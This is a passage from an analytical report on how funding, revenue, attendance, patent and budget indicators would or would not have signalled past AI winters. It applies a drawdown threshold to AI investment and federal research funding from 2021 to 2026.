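During the commercial boom, investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985 alone, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that nobody wanted to fund AI start-ups after the bubble burst, as sales of their products slumped. Venture investment would therefore probably have been a strong signal of the winter, but neither source gives the yearly amounts needed to date that signal.

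The Commerce Department, by contrast, found that the revenue of AI vendors, the firms that sell ready-made AI software, more than doubled between 1988 and 1993. That implies growth of at least 15% a year through almost all of the period usually considered the winter. By 1993, North American vendors had revenue of slightly over $200 million a year, and 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree.

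These findings conflict less than they appear to. The comparison begins in 1988, so it would not show a slump in 1986 or 1987. The department also defined AI as software, which presumably excludes the makers of Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. These companies failed more completely than any other part of the industry.

As a group, the vendors lost money even as their revenue grew. The firms that answered the department's survey made a combined profit in only one year between 1989 and 1992, and lost about $11 million on revenue of $224 million over the period. Four publicly traded vendors outside the survey lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Vendors "came and went by the dozens", so a count of firms leaving the market would have looked alarming, while the total number of firms might have changed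 little because others entered.

An observer who checked only whether famous firms were still in business would also have missed the winter. Senator follows four leading expert-system companies, Teknowledge, Inference, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp. None exists today, but all four survived beyond 1993. Other companies bought Inference and Carnegie Group in the late 1990s, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019.

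The decline of the Lisp machine makers in the late 1980s would have been easy to see, but it would have been an ambiguous sign of an AI winter. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became powerful and cheap enough to replace Lisp machines, and expert-system software moved to ordinary computers. A customer who stopped buying Lisp machines might have given up on AI or found a cheaper way to run it.

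Hiring figures could also have misled. By 1989 the computer maker DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. Few other companies could afford that expense, but anyone counting AI jobs would have taken those 59 positions as a sign of strength.

Conference attendance began to fall at about the right time. The annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) drew about 5,400 people in 1986 and just under 5,100 in 1987. The organisers blamed competition from a rival conference, which was plausible for a fall of only 6%. Nobody could have confirmed or ruled out that explanation from a single year's figures. The series also had gaps, because the AAAI held no meeting in 1981 or 1985, when the main international conference was held in North America.

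Later figures make 1987 look more significant. Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Attendance recovered fully in the early 2010s, but by then it was spread across about a dozen specialised conferences instead of two general ones. Anyone who tracked only the two older conferences might have missed the recovery.

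Patent counts would have given no sign of a winter. The number of AI-related patents issued annually in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, or roughly 22% a year. The National Academies attribute part of the increase to changes in the rules on patenting algorithms. Patents also lag the work they cover, so the growth of the late 1980s may partly reflect the preceding boom.

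Doctorates take even longer to respond. A student who entered an AI laboratory at the peak in 1986 would typically have graduated in the early 1990s, whatever happened to the field in between. In 1988 DARPA estimated that Strategic Computing had helped produce about 100 doctorates in computer science, but that figure is a running total, so it could not have shown a decline.

Universities were making AI a standard part of the computer science degree while companies were closing their AI groups. In 1978 the ACM's model curriculum recommended AI as an elective. A 1988 report on the computer science curriculum listed AI and robotics as one of nine core areas, and in 1991 a new model curriculum called for all students to study AI.

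### Why the series disagree

The relabelling already under way in 1984 continued, which is part of the answer. Systems that applied coded rules to complex processes were called "expert systems" in the 1980s, and in the 1990s companies sold the same basic idea as "business logic". Senator describes research proposals that avoided the term AI and used phrases such as "decision support" or "machine intelligence" instead.

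The label "AI" was applied inconsistently even before the winter. DARPA classed speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM's speech group did not consider its own work AI. The group used statistics and large amounts of text where AI researchers used hand-written rules, and by about 1992 its approach had become mainstream in language processing. A count based on how researchers described themselves would have left out some of the most important work of the period.

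Counting words in titles can also mislead when the sample is small. From 1989 the AAAI ran a separate conference for AI systems that organisations had put to use. By Senator's count, the word "expert" appeared in eight of its 21 paper titles in 1991, one of 19 in 1992 and five of 16 in 1993. Taken literally, these counts would mean that expert systems almost vanished in 1992 and returned in 1993.

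Companies were also building AI into other products. Database companies such as Oracle added rule-based processing to their software, and the largest holders of AI patents were manufacturers such as IBM, Hitachi and Motorola. The Commerce Department wrote that AI had "lost identity as a distinct product in the marketplace". Software vendors' revenue covered only about a third of North American spending on AI in 1993, because large organisations built most systems for themselves.

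Some of the damage had causes outside AI. The US defence budget was shrinking as the Cold War ended, and AI received more than 80% of its federal research money from the Defense Department. Many vendors told the Commerce Department that their defence sales had fallen, some sharply. The Commerce Department also attributed much of the surveyed vendors' losses to the collapse of the market for mainframes, the large central computers that corporations had relied on.

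Federal budget cuts also affected other kinds of computing, sometimes earlier. DARPA's programme for parallel computers received $24 million in 1986 instead of the hoped-for $40 million, after a deficit-reduction law forced cuts across the government. Its budget fell to $20 million in 1987, when spending on AI and robotics was $47 million. Someone comparing the two budgets in 1987 might have predicted a winter for parallel computing.

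The series that show a winter come almost entirely from the United States and Britain. Shin (2018), in *Hangul and the "Spring" of Artificial Intelligence Research in South Korea*, describes a field just getting started in South Korea. Several researchers returned from American universities and laboratories in 1985, founded an AI association, and worked on getting computers to recognise handwritten Korean. From the late 1980s, both government and industry funded them.

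Shin's publication counts rise through the period, more smoothly for articles than for books. The counts include anything with the keywords "brain" or "neuro" as well as "artificial intelligence", so some of the growth may come from neuroscience. Neither Shin nor Haigh gives yearly amounts for the rise in funding, so the strength of the Korean expansion is uncertain.

### Six years or two decades

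Historians disagree even more about when the second winter ended than about whether the first one happened. In late 2023, Haigh quoted Wikipedia as dating it to 1987–1993, but by February 2024 Wikipedia's *AI winter* article gave 1987–2000. Garvey thinks the thaw began in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Haigh, whose column described a two-decade slump, puts the recovery in the 2010s.

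The figures give little support for dating the end of the winter to 1993. Vendor revenue had grown throughout the period, so there was no decline to recover from. Total research spending was flat, and DARPA's budget for basic information sciences was still falling.

Much of the disagreement is about when a winter ends. Conference attendance fell for about 13 years after 1986 and took about 25 years from 1986 to regain its old level. This winter would date to 1986–1999 if it ended when attendance stopped falling, but would extend into the early 2010s if it ended only with a full recovery. McDermott's 1984 list of disasters, like most definitions since, described how a winter would begin but not how to tell when it was over.

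Haigh's two decades fit the book counts best. By 2010, references to AI were less than a third as common as at their peak in the 1980s. But this series tracks use of the term "AI", which recovered later than the work itself. Bell Labs' neural networks were reading handwritten digits in commercial cheque-processing machines by 1996, and researchers generally described such systems as machine learning. Haigh cautions that the fall in discussion probably understates how well AI teaching and research held up.

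The Turing Awards would have suggested an even longer winter. Four of the first ten winners were AI researchers, but after 1975 no AI researcher won until 1994, a 19-year gap that spanned the expert-systems boom. Another gap began in 1995. Prize committees reward work long after researchers have done it, so a gap in the list is weak evidence about the state of the field at the time.

The table applies the 30% rule to the evidence from both periods. Several of the signals are clear only in hindsight, because the Commerce Department published its figures in 1994 and Google's book counts did not exist until 2010.

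| Indicator | 1974–1980 | 1987–1993 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Total government funding | No signal from DARPA's computing office, whose budget was flat under Heilmeier | No signal by 1988, when the detailed federal series ends; research spending flat from 1990 |
| Narrower DARPA budgets | Signal in the late 1970s: basic computing research down about 33% | Signal in 1989: AI and robotics down at least 34%, with much of the basic AI money restored for 1991 |
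| Venture investment | No AI industry to measure | Probable signal, but no yearly figures to date it |
| Vendor revenue | No AI industry to measure | No signal: more than doubled from 1988 to 1993 |
| Lisp machine makers | Not yet in business | Signal in the late 1980s, partly because cheaper computers replaced their products |
| Society membership and conference attendance | No signal: SIGART almost tripled from 1973 to 1978 | Fall of 6% at the AAAI meeting in 1987; signal some time later, with the lowest point around 1999 |
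| Mentions of AI in books | No signal: steady growth | Signal in the 1990s; down by more than two-thirds by 2010 |
| US patents | No comparable series | No signal: up about ninefold from 1985 to 1996 |
| AI doctorates | No comparable series | Any signal likely to come only in the 1990s |
| University teaching | No signal: AI became a recommended elective | No signal: AI became a core subject |
| South Korean publications | No comparable series | No signal for articles |

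## What does a fall in AI investment show?

A fall in AI investment shows that investors and corporate buyers are spending less on AI companies. That can happen while the field is growing. Corporate investment in AI fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, more than enough to meet the 30% rule. Yet OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through that decline, and by 2025 investment had reached a new record.

### What the databases count

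Most published figures for AI investment come from the commercial databases Quid, PitchBook and Crunchbase. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses Quid. Its "private investment" means venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. "Corporate investment" also includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings.

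Only some of this money pays for AI work. A company that raises a venture round can spend the proceeds on staff and computers. When one company buys another, the money goes mainly to the former shareholders, and if the buyer pays in its own shares, the deal may involve no cash. In early 2026 the rocket company SpaceX merged with the AI developer xAI in a deal worth $250 billion, according to the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, a quarterly report on US venture capital (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). If Quid counts the merger at that value, the deal will add about as much to the 2026 total as all corporate AI investment came to in 2024.

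PitchBook counts equity investments in start-ups by outside investors, including individuals and corporations. It leaves out money start-ups receive through accelerator programmes, and it puts debt-only rounds in a separate dataset. An AI company that switches from selling shares to borrowing would therefore disappear from the main series while still raising money.

PitchBook also gives companies several labels. Stripe, which processes payments, and Ramp, which issues company cards, are both labelled "AI & machine learning" as well as "fintech". A large funding round at Stripe would presumably raise the AI total, although few people would see it as evidence about AI.

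Crunchbase publishes its figures quickly, so they leave out deals that have not yet been announced. Its figures for the third quarter of 2026 used data as of 2 October, two days after the quarter ended, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

Even a simple total varies between databases. Crunchbase put worldwide venture capital in the first three quarters of 2026 at $679 billion, according to *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元，美国风投资金转向AI算力与国防产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives $698 billion. The quarterly estimates of KPMG, an accounting firm, add up to $731 billion, the only one of the three totals above $700 billion.

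### The fall of 2021–2023

Corporate AI investment rose every year from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $360.7 billion in 2021. The table shows investment after 2021 in billions of dollars, with drawdowns in brackets.

| Year | Corporate investment | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | 39.8 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 175.4 |
| 2022 | 253.3 (29.8%) | 113.0 (22.3%) | 121.4 (30.8%) |
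| 2023 | 201.0 (44.3%) | 104.3 (28.2%) | 82.3 (53.1%) |
| 2024 | 253.0 (29.9%) | 151.5 | 92.2 (47.4%) |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 214.4 |

Under the 30% rule, corporate investment signals a winter only in 2023. It misses the threshold by 0.2 percentage points in 2022 and by 0.1 in 2024. A rule requiring two consecutive years at 30% would therefore signal no winter, while the same rule at 29% would signal one. The fall in corporate investment does not reach 50% in any year. The fall in private investment stays below 30% throughout and would signal a winter only under a looser rule, such as 25%.

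A drop in mergers and acquisitions, in which companies buy each other, accounts for 58% of the fall in corporate AI investment between 2021 and 2023. A drop in private investment, the money available to AI start-ups, accounts for only 26%.

Adjusting for inflation changes the result again. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between 2021 and 2023. In real terms, private investment fell by about 36%, enough to meet the 30% rule, and corporate investment fell by about 50%. If a threshold doesn't specify nominal or real dollars, it is unclear whether this episode meets it.

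PitchBook's figures show a deeper fall in US venture investment in AI than Quid's show in global private investment. The US total dropped from $121.2 billion in 2021 to $84.1 billion in 2022 and $70.6 billion in 2023. These are falls of 31% and 42% from the 2021 level, so both years meet the 30% rule. The number of deals fell by only 5% between 2021 and 2023, from 5,248 to 4,965, so most of the decline came from smaller deals. The average deal shrank from about $23 million to $14 million.

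Few people would now describe 2022 and 2023 as an AI winter, so the fall in investment was a false alarm. Private investment in AI was lower in 2023 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had drawn enormous public interest after its release in November 2022. Venture capital as a whole fell even more steeply, which suggests that much of the cause lay outside the field. The fall was also a poor guide to the next two years, in which private investment in AI more than tripled.

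### Figures that change after publication

A data vintage is the version of a series published at a given date. Revisions to AI investment figures can be large. The 2022 edition of the AI Index put private investment in 2021 at $93.5 billion, while the 2026 edition puts it at $145.4 billion, 56% more.

The 2023 edition reported $91.9 billion for 2022, a 26.7% decrease from 2021. Compared with the previous edition's 2021 figure of $93.5 billion, the fall would have been less than 2%, but the editors had since raised that figure to about $125 billion. In the 2026 edition's figures, the fall is 22%. A drawdown is only meaningful if both numbers come from the same edition.

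The $1.5 million threshold is probably one reason for the upward revisions. When a start-up passes it in 2024, Quid may add the company's earlier, smaller rounds to the totals for previous years. That alone would not explain a $52 billion revision, so Quid probably also found large deals it had missed, or reclassified some companies as AI companies.

Quarterly figures are also revised after publication. KPMG publishes its estimates of worldwide venture capital about two weeks after each quarter ends. KPMG's *Global VC investment remains strong, driven by AI* (2025) put the third quarter of 2025 at $120.7 billion across 7,579 deals. Three months later, KPMG's figures for the same quarter were $125.6 billion and 9,434 deals, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. The value had risen by 4% and the number of deals by 24%. If nothing else changed, the added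 deals averaged $2.6 million, so the deals that reached the database late were mainly small.

This delay makes the latest deal count look worse than it is. KPMG's first count for the fourth quarter of 2025 was 7,981 deals. That was 15% below the revised count for the third quarter, and InVenture reported a decline, but it was 5% above the first count for the third quarter. PitchBook tries to correct for this by publishing an estimated deal count next to the recorded one. GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* reports that PitchBook's analysts made a similar allowance when they described Asian deals as stable in early 2026.

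Revisions can also lower a total. KPMG first put worldwide investment in the fourth quarter of 2025 at $138.1 billion, but three months later KPMG (2026) put it at $128.6 billion, 7% less. In PitchBook's first figures, US investment in 2025 was $18.8 billion below the 2021 record, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. By July 2026 the gap in PitchBook's data had grown to $39.4 billion.

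AI's share of the total is no more stable. In October 2025, Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* cited Crunchbase data putting AI at about 46% of worldwide venture funding in the third quarter. A year later, the comparison in International Business Times implied 50% for the same quarter. Crunchbase may have added late deals or labelled more companies as AI.

None of these quarterly revisions would turn a boom into a 50% crash, but a 1% revision would be enough to change whether corporate investment met the 30% rule in 2022. A bet on such a threshold needs to specify which edition counts and how long to wait for revisions.

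### Halving from a record

If private AI investment fell by half from its 2025 level, it would still be $172.3 billion, more than in 2024 or any earlier year. It would have to fall by 56% from 2025 to return to its 2024 level, and by 70% to return to its 2023 level.

A 50% drawdown test compares investment with its earlier peak, while a level test compares it with a fixed amount, such as $100 billion a year of private investment. The two tests can give different results. In 2023, a further fall of 4% would have taken investment below $100 billion, although the drawdown was far from 50%. From the 2025 peak, investment would have to fall by 71% to meet the level test, so a 50% fall would meet only the drawdown test.

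A test based on a fixed level goes out of date as the industry grows. This happened within a year to the revenue thresholds in Remmelt and Marcus's bet. A test based on change keeps up with growth, but after a sudden jump, a return to recent conditions can count as a winter. Whether that is a mistake depends on what companies did with the extra money. If they hired staff and signed leases on the assumption that $345 billion a year would continue, a return to $172 billion would hurt them badly. If most of the jump came from a few companies stockpiling cash, hardly anyone else would notice the fall.

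Averaging over two years reduces the problem. Private investment averaged $248.1 billion in 2024 and 2025. If investment halved from its 2025 level in 2026, the two-year average would rise to $258.5 billion, so no drawdown test would signal. If investment stayed at the lower level for another year, the average would fall to $172.3 billion, a drawdown of 33%. The 30% rule would then signal a winter, a year later than it would with yearly figures.

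The same method would have prevented the false alarm of 2023. The two-year average of corporate investment fell 26%, from a peak of $307.0 billion in 2021–2022 to $227.1 billion in 2022–2023.

### A few enormous rounds

Quid recorded 5,505 private investments in AI companies in 2025. Of these, 28 were worth more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024. The average investment was $66.5 million, excluding 324 deals of undisclosed size. About 86% of the deals of known size were under $50 million, so the average was higher than most of them.

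Stanford HAI does not give the combined value of the 28 largest deals, but it lists some of them, including OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round. If Quid counted both rounds in full, the 2025 total would be $291.7 billion without them, or 15% lower. Growth since 2024 would drop from 128% to 93%, with the large 2024 rounds still included.

US start-up investment became much more concentrated in 2026. In the first quarter, five companies received $195.6 billion (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026). PitchBook's total for all US start-ups that quarter was $267.2 billion, so the rest shared $71.6 billion. Huxiu identifies the five as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the self-driving car company Waymo and the data company Databricks.

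No later quarter matched that one. The table gives venture capital for all industries in billions of dollars. Some of the Crunchbase and PitchBook figures are approximate because they are differences between published totals.

| Series | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Fall from Q1 to Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, KPMG | 332.9 | 227.4 | 170.9 | 49% |
| World, Crunchbase | 308 | 212 | 159 | 48% |
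| United States, PitchBook | 267 | 146 | 103 | 61% |

The first two KPMG figures come from KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) and the third from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). All three series had already fallen by more than 30% in the second quarter.

AI funding fell at least as fast as the total. By Crunchbase's count, AI companies raised $102 billion in the third quarter, or 64% of the total. Their share had been higher in both previous quarters, so AI funding fell by at least 48% in six months. Anyone who applied the 30% rule to quarterly data would have declared an AI investment winter in the middle of 2026.

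Compared with earlier years, the same quarter looks like a boom. Crunchbase's first estimate for AI funding in the third quarter of 2025 was about $45 billion, less than half the latest figure. Dominguez reports that 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in US start-ups in the first three quarters of 2026 went to AI. Subtracting PitchBook's figure for the first half leaves about $71 billion for the third quarter, as much as US AI companies raised in all of 2023.

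Most of the fall came from the largest rounds. In the first quarter, ten deals brought in more than $206 billion worldwide, $122 billion of it for OpenAI. In the second, the ten largest deals brought in $105 billion, according to KPMG (2026). Without those deals, the worldwide total fell by no more than 4%, from at most $126.9 billion to $122.4 billion, compared with 32% when they are included.

By the third quarter, large funding rounds were smaller but more common. International Business Times reports that a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, up from 14 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. The largest rounds were $5 billion each, for Databricks and the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence.

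Removing the largest rounds from the total can also reveal weakness among smaller deals. US start-ups in all industries raised roughly $106 billion through deals under $100 million in 2025 and $51.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a slightly slower pace. Total investment was running at more than twice its 2025 rate, so the growth came from deals of $100 million or more.

The largest funding rounds matter because OpenAI and Anthropic pay for a large part of the industry's research and computing, and a winter might begin with their failure to raise money. A forecaster would learn more from two investment series, one with the ten largest deals and one without.

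The timing of giant rounds is hard to interpret because investors often pay in instalments or count earlier promises. Stanford and colleagues note that $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in the second quarter of 2026 had been committed earlier, so only $50 billion was new. If investors fail to pay an instalment that the database has already counted, the published figures may not change.

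Venture investment can also fall because successful companies leave the private market. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $218 billion in the first half of 2026, or 39% of all venture capital worldwide by KPMG's count. Both have filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Money they raise on the stock market will not appear in venture figures. Their listings alone could reduce venture investment by more than 30%, even though they would be a sign of investors' confidence. Corporate investment, as Stanford HAI defines it, would at least include the public offerings themselves.

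### Suppliers and governments as investors

Traditional venture funds provide only part of the money in these series. US venture funds raised about $72 billion from their own backers in the first half of 2026, while US start-ups took in $412.7 billion. The funds could draw on money raised in earlier years, but much of the difference must have come from corporations, state-owned investment funds and other large investors.

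Many corporate investors sell to the AI companies they invest in. Huxiu reports that Nvidia made more than $40 billion of equity investments in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud providers tie their investments to long-term contracts for computing power. It also attributes 87.9% of the value of US AI venture deals to corporate investors, but that figure probably includes the full value of every round a corporation joined, rather than only the corporations' own contributions.

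Such deals can make the same money appear in several indicators. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory. The laboratory uses the money to rent computers from a cloud company, which spends it on Nvidia's chips. Private investment, capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue each rise by $10 billion, although all the money came from Nvidia. A quorum rule that treated the three as separate evidence would count one decision by Nvidia three times.

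The circle can also hide the start of a downturn. If other investors become cautious, Nvidia has a reason to invest more, because its customers need the money to keep buying chips. Nvidia's profits would then sustain investment for a while. Once Nvidia stopped investing, all three indicators would fall together, and the effect of one company's decision would look like a broader decline. Who invests is therefore worth tracking along with the total.

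The main gap in the data for China is government money. Quid recorded $12.4 billion of private AI investment there in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. But Quid does not account for China's government guidance funds, which invest public money for profit and to further the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors put in $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025.

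A fall in Chinese private investment might therefore mean that the state had taken over more of the funding. The Chinese government could also cut its spending on AI companies severely without changing Quid's figures. The estimate of $184 billion covers 24 years, and the AI Index gives no yearly breakdown, so it cannot be used to track yearly changes in state spending.

A global AI investment winter could be almost entirely American, because the United States accounted for 83% of private AI investment in 2025. If US investment halved and every other country's stayed the same, the world total would fall by 41%.

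### Data centres and chips

Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies is a second, larger measure of the money going into AI. Ma's October projections put the 2026 total for five of them at nearly $800 billion, more than twice the private investment that Quid recorded for all AI companies in 2025. These companies publish audited accounts, so their reported totals are more reliable than estimates of private deals. However, the totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

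Adding capital expenditure to private investment would count some money twice. AI laboratories spend much of the money they raise from investors on renting computers, and the cloud companies use that income to help pay for their data centres.

Capital expenditure is slow to fall because companies commit to it years ahead. Suppose a company's orders for data centres grow from $40 billion to $60 billion and then $90 billion over three years, and it pays for each year's orders in three equal yearly instalments. In the third year it spends $63 billion. It then loses confidence and halves its orders to $45 billion a year. Because the company is still paying for earlier orders, its spending rises to $65 billion in the first year of lower orders, then falls to $60 billion in the second and $45 billion in the third. The 30% rule would signal only in the third year of lower orders.

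Some actual commitments are longer than this. In 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for computing power from Oracle, beginning in 2027. Google promised $40 billion for data centres in Texas through 2027, and Amazon more than $35 billion for India by 2030. Companies may never spend some of the money in such announcements. A contract also depends on the customer's ability to pay. If OpenAI could not raise enough to pay Oracle, spending that had seemed fixed until 2031 could stop quite suddenly.

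New orders would therefore give an earlier warning than spending, but companies do not report them consistently. Nvidia's revenue is a partial substitute. It might fall before capital expenditure does, because customers can cut chip orders while they finish buildings already under construction. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter that Henrikh cited in October 2026, and its total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November.

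Nvidia's revenue might not fall as soon as demand for its chips does. When customers want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, they wait in a queue. Demand could then drop by a fifth without affecting revenue until the queue had cleared. Revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to an AI winter. Export controls might close off a market, or customers might switch to chips from another supplier, including those Google designs for itself.

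The cost of borrowing may change sooner than any of these amounts. Dominguez, summarising a report in the newsletter Newcomer, writes that bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, were yielding 15% in October 2026, but its business plan depended on rates closer to 6%. Borrowing $10 billion at 15% would cost it $1.5 billion a year in interest, instead of $600 million at 6%. Firmus, another data-centre company, had withdrawn its plan to sell shares to the public. Neither event would appear in a venture capital series as a fall in investment, and data centres already under construction would keep capital expenditure high for some time after lenders began lending less.

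## What do research grants show?

A fall in research grants shows that governments are paying for less AI research. They may have lost confidence in AI or be cutting science in general. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have cut federal AI research by about a third, although it named AI as a priority. Congress rejected most of the cuts to the main science agencies.

### Counting public AI research

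Some agencies publish their own totals for AI, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities.

A broader count covers the whole federal government. Since the fiscal 2020 budget, agencies have reported their AI research to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD separates "core AI", research mainly about AI, such as machine learning, from a "crosscut" of AI work within other fields, such as robotics and cybersecurity. Each agency therefore has to decide how much of a robotics project counts as AI.

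A third method is to search the titles and descriptions of individual awards for words such as "machine learning".

The table gives five figures for the National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI funding in fiscal 2024, which ended on 30 September 2024. They come from NSF's budget chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* and two editions of the National Science and Technology Council's NITRD report, the *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) and the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

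| Count of NSF's AI funding, fiscal 2024 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| NITRD report of November 2024, core AI only | 400 |
| NITRD report of November 2024, core and crosscut | 603 |
| NSF's own table | 636 |
| NITRD report of May 2026, core AI only | 550 |
| NITRD report of May 2026, core and crosscut | 825 |

The highest figure is more than twice the lowest. The later report includes about $31 million of supplementary money in core AI, which explains only a small part of the gap. Across all agencies, the total for fiscal 2024 rose from $3.0 billion in the earlier edition to $3.9 billion in the later one, a 30% revision that is as large as the fall that would signal a winter.

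Estimates of military AI spending vary even more with the method. In *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024), Deltek, a market research firm, found $21 billion for AI in the Defense Department's plans for research and procurement. The NITRD report of November 2024 lists about $676 million for AI research at the department, including DARPA, for the same year. Deltek's figure includes military equipment purchases, so it could keep rising while research spending shrank.

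A keyword search for "artificial intelligence" alone could show a collapse in AI grants in 2027 that is only a change of name. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace that term in federal use with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The NITRD group that coordinates AI research now calls its subject "Super Intelligence R&D", but other agencies still wrote "AI" in December, as Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Unlike the relabelling of the 1990s, this change doesn't indicate that AI has a poor reputation, since Trump considers "super" more accurate.

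### From request to spending

Federal research money passes through several stages, and each produces its own figures. The president requests a budget, Congress appropriates money, agencies award it as grants, and universities spend it.

| Figure | When it becomes available |
|---|---|
| Request | Five to eight months before the fiscal year begins |
| Appropriation | Around the start of the year, but often months late |
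| Awards made | Within about six months of the end of the year |
| Money spent | Over about three years after each award |
| NITRD's "actual" AI total | Roughly 14 to 20 months after the end of the year |

Budget requests are published before appropriations but predict them poorly. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists every request and appropriation since fiscal 2008. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the request for NSF fell by 62%, from $10.2 billion to $3.9 billion, while the appropriation fell by less than 1%, from $8.83 billion to $8.75 billion. Applying the 30% rule to requests would have produced a false alarm. Requests can also be too high, as in fiscal 2024, when the Biden administration asked for $11.4 billion and NSF received $9.1 billion.

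An appropriation does not guarantee spending. Congress gave NSF $234 million in emergency funding for research equipment and construction in fiscal 2025. Trump cancelled it because he said the needs were not emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The cancellation explains the entire difference between NSF's funding in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

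The number of awards can fall much faster than the budget. NSF made 8,377 awards in fiscal 2025, a decrease of 21%, according to a fact sheet from AIMBE (2026), a society for medical and biological engineers. NSF's appropriation fell by only 2.6% that year. An agency can make fewer awards from the same budget by making each one larger or by paying for several years of a project at once. A count of awards then exaggerates the loss of money, though it correctly shows that fewer applicants succeeded.

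Spending is the slowest measure to respond, because NSF research grants last three years on average and payments for earlier awards continue after new awards fall. If an agency halved its awards and universities spent each grant evenly over three years, spending would be down 17% in the first year, 33% in the second and 50% in the third, so the fall would meet the 30% rule in the second year.

Even current budgets can be hard to follow. SCSP (2024), a US think tank on technology and security, says that agencies have no standard, timely way to report AI research funding. It adds that individual programmes are harder to track under the temporary budgets that Congress passes when it has not agreed on a full-year budget.

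### The budget disputes of 2025 and 2026

The White House said in May 2025 that its fiscal 2026 budget would keep up support for AI and quantum research at the most important agencies, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). The NITRD figures show a fall, but the size of the fall depends on the baseline. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

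| | Core AI | Core and crosscut |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, request | 1,955 | 3,316 |
| Fiscal 2025, later estimate | 2,357 | 4,191 |
| Fiscal 2026, request | 1,834 | 2,823 |
| Fall from the 2025 request | 6% | 15% |
| Fall from the 2025 estimate | 22% | 33% |

Only the last of these four falls meets the 30% rule. That fall probably overstates the cut, because it compares a request with an estimate of what agencies received. The National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to invest more in high-priority areas than they requested. Comparing one request with another avoids that problem, but the two editions may not have counted AI in the same way.

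The proposal did not protect AI overall. All federal computing research would also have fallen by 33%, but the agencies differed. The next table includes both core and crosscut AI, in millions of dollars.

| Agency | AI, 2024 actual | AI, 2025 estimate | AI, 2026 request | Change in AI from 2025 | Change in all computing research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 | −42% | −57% |
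| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 | −41% | −41% |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | 408 | 560 | 449 | −20% | −16% |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 | −25% | +8% |
| All agencies | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 | −33% | −33% |

NSF shielded AI from part of the cut, while the request for NIH reduced AI in line with the rest of its computing research. DARPA's AI budget would have fallen while its total for computing grew, mostly in electronics. Such a shift suggests a loss of interest in AI more strongly than an equal cut everywhere would, but DARPA's AI funding can also fall because its programmes have fixed end dates. When DARPA asked for $33 million less for AI in fiscal 2025, it said this was because five programmes were finishing.

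Congress then "largely rejected" the request, according to *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026) from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. NIH's budget rose by 4%, from $46.8 billion to $48.7 billion, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). The NITRD report with the proposed 33% cut came out in May 2026, after Congress had decided.

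AI appears to have done better than other fields in fiscal 2025, when NSF's awards fell by a fifth. NITRD's estimate of NSF's AI funding rose by 8% that year, while core AI funding stayed flat. NSF's own tables show a 52% increase, from $636 million to $965 million. A broader definition of AI may account for much of the difference. These figures measure money, so NSF could still have made fewer but larger AI awards. NSF's AI total for fiscal 2026 was undetermined in April, halfway through that fiscal year.

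NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. Because of the change in NSF's tables, the 2026 request was a 3% increase on the 2024 figure, while the 2027 request is a 32% cut from the 2025 figure, enough to meet the 30% rule.

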